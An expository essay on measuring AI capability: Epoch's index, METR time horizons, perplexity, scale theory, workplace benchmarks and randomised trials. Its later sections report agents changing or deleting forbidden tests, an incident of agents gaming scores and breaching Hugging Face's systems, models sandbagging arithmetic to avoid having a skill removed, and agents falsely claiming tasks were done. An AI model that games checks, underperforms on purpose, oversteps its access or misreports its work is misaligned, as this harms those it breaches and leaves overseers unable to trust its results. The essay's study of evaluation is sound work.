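A scale that stops at the human level can't show how far beyond it a system has gone, or how fast systems are improving. Two widely quoted measures have no such ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number. The nonprofit evaluator METR devised the other, the time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task a system can do. Both place every system on a single scale, which is reasonable only if systems that do better at one kind of task tend to do better at others.

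### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that benchmark scores are highly correlated, even between benchmarks from nominally different domains. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) compares this to the correlations among human test scores, which psychologists summarise in a general factor or an IQ score.

Scores on different tests may rise together because every task draws on the same underlying ability. Epoch AI suggests that this might be the length of text over which a system can keep reasoning coherently. But scores would also rise together if developers worked on every domain separately before each release, for example by buying training data for law, mathematics and coding. This could happen even if improving in one domain didn't help with the others.

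Epoch AI has some evidence that systems improve even in domains that developers ignored, which separate effort alone wouldn't explain. Systems have got better at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, which asks them to rebuild large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in those with plenty. Both tests have checkable answers, though, and Epoch AI considers it less clear how far gains spread to work that is harder to check.

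Model size is another candidate, since larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed open models' public leaderboard scores on the parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. Ordinary factor analysis, the technique behind psychologists' lists of human abilities, produced one dominant factor that appeared to be little more than a proxy for the number of parameters. Psychologists never had to allow for anything like this, because people have no equivalent of model size that predicts their marks in every subject.

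Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several distinct abilities, and those abilities explain its scores, with some allowance for measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new statistical model fitted the data better on measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate an AI model's size and training to its performance. Desai and colleagues had not made this correction for size when they found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked models alike.

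The result weakens the case that the common factor is general intelligence, but doesn't rule it out, because size might improve scores by raising some general ability. The leaderboard also covers open models of known size, while the leading developers keep the sizes of their models secret. An experiment would be more informative than more correlations. Researchers could give one of two copies of a model extra training in a single domain, then compare the copies' scores in other domains.

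To predict how a system will do on a task nobody has tested, it matters a great deal whether its scores come from one general ability or from separate work on fifty benchmarks. A general ability would carry over to the new task, but the separate work might not. The difference hardly matters for ranking systems on familiar kinds of test.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A saturated benchmark can't separate strong models, and one that is too hard can't separate weak ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty together. They treat each benchmark as one big item:

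score = σ( α(C − D) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α shows how sharply the benchmark separates systems near that point. Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

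On a benchmark with α = 1, a system that scores 88% has a C about 2 units above D, and one that scores 27% has a C about 1 unit below D, so their C values are about 3 units apart.

The same arithmetic can compare systems that never took the same test. Suppose system M scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, both with a slope of 1. The hard benchmark must be 3 units harder. If system N scores 73% on the hard benchmark, its ability is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and 2 units above M's ability, and it would probably score about 98% on the easy one.

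Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes to match. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary. In the original paper, zero was the difficulty of a commonsense test called WinoGrande, and GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. The published index puts the same measure on a different scale, where GPT-5 is at 150.

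In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Six days later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2. In September, Epoch AI had estimated the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ivanov quotes Epoch AI's figure as 16.6 in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a post from the end of November.

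A single number loses some information. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores. The errors also showed a pattern. Some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests images as well as text, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies aim for different strengths.

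### Time horizons

An index value of 174 means nothing to someone who hasn't seen the other values. METR's measure is easier to grasp. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, mostly in software and related research. It then runs an AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In Lewis's notation,

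chance of success = σ( α(log h − log t) ),

where t is the human time for the task and h is the agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This is the same S-curve as in the index, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The important difference is that METR gets the difficulty from human working times instead of inferring it from the models' scores.

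Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon, with a slope of 1 and base-2 logarithms. It should succeed on 73% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 27% of two-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this agent would be 23 minutes. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can reliably finish one-hour jobs.

Time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The recent pace has been faster, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra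 considered the forecast much too conservative.

By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take people instead of timing anyone. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, had raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Even so, METR (2026) acknowledged that the revised set had few tasks the newest models could not do.

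METR made a larger change in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new round of tests and METR's own capability index. Newsroom America reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse. As tasks get longer, METR has to rely more on estimates of how long people would take, because few people will spend months on a task in order to be timed.

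### What the numbers leave open

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, and Lewis object to how people read charts of these measures. Their objection depends on a distinction between types of scale.

| Type of scale | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which is greater | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Also how the differences compare | Temperature in Celsius |
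| Ratio | Also how many times greater | Time, or temperature in kelvin |

Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. Saying that AI progress has sped up requires at least an interval scale, like Celsius, and saying that one system is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero.

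The share of correct answers is a ratio scale, since 60% is 1.5 times 40%, but getting six answers out of ten right instead of four doesn't mean someone is 50% better at mathematics. Lizka notes that a model that gains 20 percentage points on the 300 problems of FrontierMath might be better at mathematics in general, or might have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required.

Lewis argues that item response theory doesn't solve this problem, because the intervals depend on the S-curve that the researchers chose. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% is a gain of one unit, and so is going from 88% to 95%. If capability rose in a straight line with the score, the first gain would be more than three times the second. The data barely distinguish between the two. In a comparison by Epoch AI that Lewis cites, the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation, and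 a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% explained 86.8%. If each benchmark can have its own curve, and the only requirement is that higher capability never lowers the score, then the scores can only rank the systems.

Lewis accepts that choosing another curve for all benchmarks wouldn't change the overall picture much. The larger worry is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Benchmark makers want tests that separate the current leaders, so each generation of models is measured on a different set. The index began rising faster in mid-2024, around the time that developers introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. But benchmark makers were also releasing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited those models. In the index's data, Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the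 older ones. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, since the slopes could be steeper without distorting any model's estimated capability.

Time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, but that doesn't make capability proportional to them. Lewis tests proportionality on two successive models, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute step between them would exceed all the progress AI had made up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone who used both models would accept. On a logarithmic scale, the step is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from a one-minute horizon to 293 minutes.

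These numbers are uncertain. Even if 293 minutes is exact, the interval that Cotra reports for Opus 4.6 means the step could be anything from a tenth of a doubling to almost four doublings. The argument doesn't depend on the numbers, because when any quantity doubles at a steady rate, the latest doubling adds as much as everything before it.

Lewis also suggests why horizons might grow exponentially while ability doesn't. The time a person needs for a problem rises steeply as the problem gets harder for them. A child who hasn't memorised the times tables needs a little longer than an adult for 7 × 8, but most adults would need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics can do in an afternoon. Psychologists who study response times commonly model them as growing exponentially with difficulty minus ability. If that is right, steady gains in ability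 would produce exponential growth in the horizon because of how the time people need increases with difficulty.

The timings also depend on who does the tasks. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors at tasks taken from METR's code. If the engineers' times were used, every horizon on such tasks would be about a tenth as long, but the doubling time would stay the same because all the horizons would shrink by the same factor.

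### Replies to Lewis

Lizka distrusts most benchmark charts but makes an exception for time horizons, because they estimate a quantity that exists outside the test. This seems right for claims about hours. "Agents can now do software tasks twice as long as they could in spring" can be true even if no one can define capability. But it doesn't follow directly that agents are twice as capable. Someone might defend that inference by treating capability as economic usefulness, since employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis takes this defence seriously but finds the link between horizons and measured productivity loose.

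Another reply is that independent measures agree. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the logarithm of METR's horizons and found that they matched closely (R² = 0.85). On their fitted line, a year's progress at the frontier (0.55 units) corresponds to horizons about 7.6 times longer. This is good evidence that both measures rank systems in much the same order. But it also means that the straight line on Epoch AI's chart and the upward curve on METR's show roughly the same data in different units, so neither can be the true shape of AI progress.

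Lewis also doubts that the two measures are independent evidence about acceleration. METR's original suite combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend in its scores steepened at about the point where models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply because they involve many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that gets 97% of steps right completes it 54% of the time. Steady improvement per step would therefore look like a sudden speed-up once models reached the longer tasks.

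Counting all the short tasks that Opus 4.6 failed as successes surprisingly lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, which supports this account. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so without them it drops more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

A version of item response theory in which every test had the same slope would have real intervals. One unit of capability would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every test, much as a 100-point lead in chess ratings means the same chance of winning at any level. Lewis responds that this scale would properly measure the ability to answer benchmark questions, which isn't the ability the questions are supposed to measure.

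Some scales are still better than others. Lewis grants that people can rule out absurd scales and can often put gaps in rough order. For example, they can judge that North Korea and the United States differ more in democracy than the United States and Iceland do. Early thermometers gave different readings because mercury and alcohol expand differently, until physicists had a theory of heat they could use to correct them. AI researchers don't yet have a comparable theory. The closest they have is a theory of how well a model predicts text.

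### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. If the model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. If the probability is always one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Perplexity depends on the choice of text, but it doesn't require anyone to choose questions, as a benchmark does.

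Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that AI companies compare their models this way (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He regards progress at prediction as the key to understanding advances in AI. He wants companies to adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. To start, he published figures for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a held-out sample of the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

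Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, pretraining. But loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code by being rewarded for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures from Kaplan's reply, including scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

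| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. This is a worse problem than the one Lewis describes, because here even the order of the models differs between the two measures.

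*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models answer four yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% each time, so its best guess is always correct, and its perplexity is 1.67. The second gives the right answer 99% on three questions and 40% on the fourth, so it gets one wrong, but its perplexity is lower, and therefore better, at 1.27.

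Kaplan also objects to capping loss, because companies could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test, and because a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that the measure misses at least half of what matters and is hard to compare between companies, but still thinks every leading company should publish it. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. The measure may track progress well, but it doesn't let anyone predict which abilities would appear at a value of 0.70.

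Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov stresses is uncertain, a cap would at most halve the rate of progress. Measuring perplexity on web text instead of code made little difference. The gains at fixed perplexity also suggest that size isn't the only reason scores rise together, because developers can raise the index a long way without making the model better at predicting text.

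### Which claims about acceleration survive

Some claims don't depend on the units. If one company's model reaches a given index value eight months after a rival's, the delay is eight months on any scale that ranks the systems in the same order. Switching between such scales also doesn't change the date on which a horizon passes one week, or which of two companies took longer to get from one fixed level to another.

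Changing the scale of a measure can add or remove a gradual bend in its curve. If an index rises by the same amount every year, progress looks steady. The exponential of the same index shows progress accelerating, and its logarithm shows progress slowing down. People who infer from METR's chart that AI ability is growing exponentially get that result because they measure ability in minutes of task length rather than in doublings.

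Sudden breaks are sturdier. If C is the old reading and g(C) the new one, the speed on the new scale is

speed on new scale = g′(C) × speed on old scale.

C is the same just before and just after a break, so g′(C) cancels out of the comparison between the two rates of progress. If progress on the index doubles from 7 points a year to 14, it also doubles at that moment on every smooth rescaling. Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their method could detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months. But the method can't show whether the models or the tests changed, which is the question Lewis raises about 2024.

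If the Epoch index's scale is distorted at some level, the distortion should affect every company's models when they reach that level, while a change in research methods can reach different companies at different dates. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, finds that the 2024 speed-up on the index came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. By then they had already passed through the range where OpenAI's had sped up. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI went from 127 to 142.5 between GPT-4o and o1, and Anthropic went from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. A distortion at one fixed level therefore can't explain both speed-ups. A set of benchmarks that favours reasoning models still might, if Anthropic came to rely on reasoning training later.

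The cause of Anthropic's speed-up is a separate dispute. METR estimated in November that AI might be roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. nostalgebraist asks why the speed-up shouldn't instead be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving a year later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check which explanation is right.

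The sharpest break is in OpenAI's perplexity figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Neither the Epoch index nor METR's index shows a matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If all three measures were smooth rescalings of one ability, a break in one would have to appear in the others. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer, which perplexity doesn't capture.

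Even if the break is real, it may be weak evidence about the future trend. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The steep fall should then level off when the backlog is used up, whereas it should continue if AI systems are speeding up the research itself.

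## Whether test results hold outside the test

The Epoch index and METR's time horizon measure how AI systems do on tests, but most people read them to learn what the systems can do at work. That inference depends on external validity, the degree to which a test result holds for other tasks, settings and uses. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, says he is fairly sure that models with high scores on GPQA Diamond can answer other questions like the ones in it. People often go further and conclude that such models can do PhD-level science, which involves much more than answering questions.

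External validity can fail because real tasks differ from test items in ways that affect success, or because a system behaves differently in a test than it does elsewhere.

### Tests built from paid work

One way to check is to give AI systems work that somebody has already paid a person to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 freelance projects from 23 fields. It compared each agent's work with what the freelancer had delivered, and counted a project as automated if a reasonable client would have accepted the agent's version. The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. A reader who cites these figures in a comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that 45.6% of the failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. The same reader notes that GPT-5 scored 57 out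 of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of human abilities.

The results date from October 2025, and developers have since replaced all the leading models. Many of the projects also involved video, sound or 3D design, which most office jobs don't.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six newer models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

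Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Epoch AI would have rejected any of the models' work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

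The average leaves out a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI dropped because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping such tasks keeps the test useful for tracking the rest, but it means the score can't show how much of Epoch AI's work AI can already do. Eleven tasks at one research group are also a narrow sample of office work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a follow-up in November. Again, none of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two in the title, which top Epoch AI's own capabilities index. The index may still rank the models correctly for this kind of work, but a record score on it doesn't mean a model can do the work unaided.

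### Working with colleagues

Part of the gap may come from the way organisations work. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical difficulty, which remains even when someone has all the information and authority they need, from the organisational difficulty of getting that information and authority. In the paper's example, an employee has to work out other employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but it could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of these sources may conflict.

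Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found only 118, or 23%, whose developers claim to include any organisational difficulty. Hardly any involve working with colleagues. Two of the four researchers work for Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, so they have an interest in demand for new kinds of benchmark.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes one of the exceptions, a simulated software company. An agent gets a short handover note and has eight hours to carry out a development assignment in a real open-source project. It must learn most of the requirements by questioning 26 simulated colleagues and searching the company's records. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026). An agent completes an assignment only if it passes every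 hidden test.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the tests of new functions but completed only 7 of the 101 assignments. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% and completed 8. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

The all-or-nothing rule could explain much of the gap between 63% and 8%. Suppose an assignment has eight independent requirements and an agent meets each one 70% of the time. It would complete about 6% of such assignments (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). If it met each requirement 92% of the time, it would complete about half. The rule suits an employer who needs the whole feature. But a human engineer's first version often fails some tests too, so the 8% doesn't show how far agents are from matching an ordinary employee.

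Organisational difficulty was clearly part of the problem. On average, Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague, but it learned only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. However, GPT-6 Astra seldom got every part of a large job right even when the researchers gave it all the requirements at the start. It passed about 79% of the tests but completed only eight assignments.

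Agents also misjudged whether they had finished. Of 826 requirements that Opus 5.5 reported as done, 255 failed their tests. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found similar unsupported claims of completion when coding agents built other agents.

Results are more encouraging in another simulated workplace, *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026). Each of its 56 nine-hour workdays includes routine duties, 15 simulated colleagues and a project that the agent can't finish without other departments. The agent solves a day only if it does everything required and nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. SWE-CoWork's scoring is also all-or-nothing, so strict scoring doesn't always produce scores as low as SWE-CoWork's. ORGWorld's days consist largely of following company procedures, which may suit models better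 than writing thousands of lines of code. Fable 5.2 is also newer than the two top-scoring models on SWE-CoWork.

Both tests use simulated colleagues, played by GPT-5.6 Terra in SWE-CoWork and scripted in ORGWorld. Real colleagues might volunteer a missing fact or lose patience with repeated questions. *CoworkerBench* (2026) compares benchmarks of this kind by the checks their makers report, including measuring how often the simulated people depart from their instructions and repeating the test with a different model or real people in the role. Without such checks, a low score might partly reflect an unhelpful simulated colleague.

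### Tasks that need judgement

Programs can grade the work in both simulated companies, but the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added to METR's tests in November depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

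Models are improving at such work, though. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet that bar without being useful to METR.

Newsroom America reports a similar gap at OpenAI, whose models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. People disagree about how to interpret this. METR's tasks were both easier and simpler to check, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the gap. A better experiment would use pairs of tasks that take skilled people equally long, where only one task in each pair has a checkable answer.

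Agents probably do better when they can check their work, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can verify answers, as in mathematics and coding. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents rebuild existing software. An agent receives a program's documentation and a working copy, but not the source code, so it can compare its own version with the original as often as it needs to. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, says AI can rebuild a program whose original runs to about 16,000 lines. He guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks. SWE-CoWork's assignments need much less code, but its agents can't see the tests used to judge whether they have finished. A long job with constant feedback may therefore be easier for an agent than a shorter one without it.

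### What a randomised trial measures

Employers also want to know how much AI helps the people they already have. A benchmark doesn't measure this, because it estimates how often a system succeeds by itself. A randomised trial assigns people or tasks by lot to work with or without AI, and estimates

effect of AI = average result with AI − average result without AI.

How well a system does a task alone can easily differ from how much it helps people do it. Someone can save hours by starting from a system's good first draft, even if the system never finishes the job alone. A system that does well alone may add nothing if its users could already do the task, don't know what to ask, or can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

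AI models had done well on written biology tests. To test whether they could also help novices in a real laboratory, Hong et al. (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work there with or without AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

The difference in how many people completed the whole sequence is not statistically significant, but so few did that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. On one task, growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of significance. The trial therefore rules out that models of that date enabled most novices to do the whole sequence, but they may have helped modestly. It can't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would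 do.

METR ran its first trial with software developers in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate how much AI helps them.

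Benchmarks of the time made the same generation of models look better than the trial did. AI Engineer's account of a talk by METR's Joel Becker suggests one reason. The human times for METR's benchmark tasks came from skilled people who were new to the particular task, while the developers in the trial already knew their code. An agent can therefore match the people who set the benchmark times and still be slower than the developers.

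That result no longer describes current tools. METR reported in February 2026 that more recent models appear to speed developers up materially. It also concluded that its trial design had become unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks when they expected AI to save them time. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of all tasks and doesn't affect the rest. If developers withhold every task that AI speeds up, the trial will show no effect.

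The other problem is that developers now run several agents at once. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand and three with an agent, but a developer can supervise three agents at the same time. Each task takes 50% longer, yet the developer finishes three tasks in three hours instead of six. A trial that measures time per task would show a slowdown even though output had doubled.

Even when AI tools make each developer more productive, the company's results may not improve as much. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output didn't rise in proportion. After firms adopted agents, reviews of new code took longer and more of the code needed revision, so review became a bottleneck. The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so this evidence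 is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, but few trials could follow effects through a whole company.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics provides evidence in the other direction. In 2026, AI systems proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-open problems, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

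Language models' proofs of open conjectures avoid two of the main weaknesses of benchmarks. Nobody had found the answers, so they can't have been in the training data. The test is also the real task, because research mathematicians try to prove open conjectures. The proofs refute the idea that language models can only repeat what they have read. The weaker claim that they recombine known techniques is harder to refute, but much human mathematics does that too.

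The proofs are less informative about general ability, because success in one field can't replace evidence from others. People or programs can check a proposed proof step by step, so proving a conjecture resembles MirrorCode more than a typical office job. GPT-6 Astra could help with research mathematics, but when Epoch AI gave it a small experiment to run, it mistook the effect of its own faulty settings for a discovery.

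Individual proofs don't show how reliable a system is, since developers can announce the problems it solved without listing the ones it failed on. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems makes failures visible by collecting unsolved problems in advance. Each comes with a program that can check a solution. Burnham calls these constraints "admittedly somewhat unnatural", since most interesting open problems don't have solutions that a program can verify. He also thinks AI systems are not very good at finding suitable problems for the benchmark, a task that takes mathematical judgement.

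### When the test changes the behaviour

Even when the task is realistic, a score can mislead if the system behaves differently because it is being tested.

One reason test results may not hold outside the test is that models can often recognise when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, had models judge whether each of 1,000 conversations came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Recognising a test matters if the model then tries harder or behaves more carefully than it would in real use, but it doesn't by itself invalidate a score.

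Evaluators can check whether a system behaves differently when it recognizes a test by running the same task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. If the results match, recognition probably made little difference on that task. Evaluators can also build test items from real requests, which contain fewer signs of being a test.

A system can also exploit the grader to get credit without doing the work. According to KIberblick, agents were expressly forbidden to change the existing tests in 94 SWE-CoWork assignments, but they changed or deleted test code in 15 of them. Barres and colleagues mention a far more serious case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to try to game their scores and ended up breaching the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

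Evaluators who catch this behaviour still have to decide how to score it. METR faced that choice when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports three estimates from the same runs, each based on a different assumption about the attempts METR flagged.

| Treatment of flagged attempts | Time horizon | Assumption about the flagged tasks |
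|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | Sol couldn't have done them honestly |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | Sol would have done as well on them as on similar tasks |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Sol could have done them all honestly |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, changing the scoring rule shifts the estimate as much as a year and a half of progress would. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Its standard method counts flagged attempts as failures, which is reasonable for someone who needs honest work but may understate what Sol could do. It would be better to close the loophole and rerun the task, though this takes time and the repaired task may have other loopholes.

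A model might deliberately score low if a high score would lead to something it has learned to avoid. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen with arithmetic problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when the documents it had read gave it a reason to do well, but only 34% when it had read that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove its skill at arithmetic. That model is long out of date and the set-up was artificial, but the experiment shows that a low score doesn't always mean a lack of ability.

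A model may perform worse on a test than it is able to, which psychologists describe as a gap between competence and performance. The usual remedy is to make the test clearer, but that won't help if the model is failing on purpose. Evaluators can look for odd patterns, such as a model that misses easy problems while solving harder ones of the same kind. They can also train the model briefly on similar problems, because an ability it already has should reappear much faster than it could learn a new one. This works best when someone can recognise a correct answer. If a model designs a mediocre evaluation for METR, it is much harder to tell whether the model could have done better.

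## Whether the field's testing culture has been adequate

Testers know how to calculate error bars, keep items private and alter puzzles to expose shortcuts, but many published results include none of this. Some critics blame the habits of AI research as a whole. Their charge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Claims that AI systems have general abilities go further than the tests behind them.
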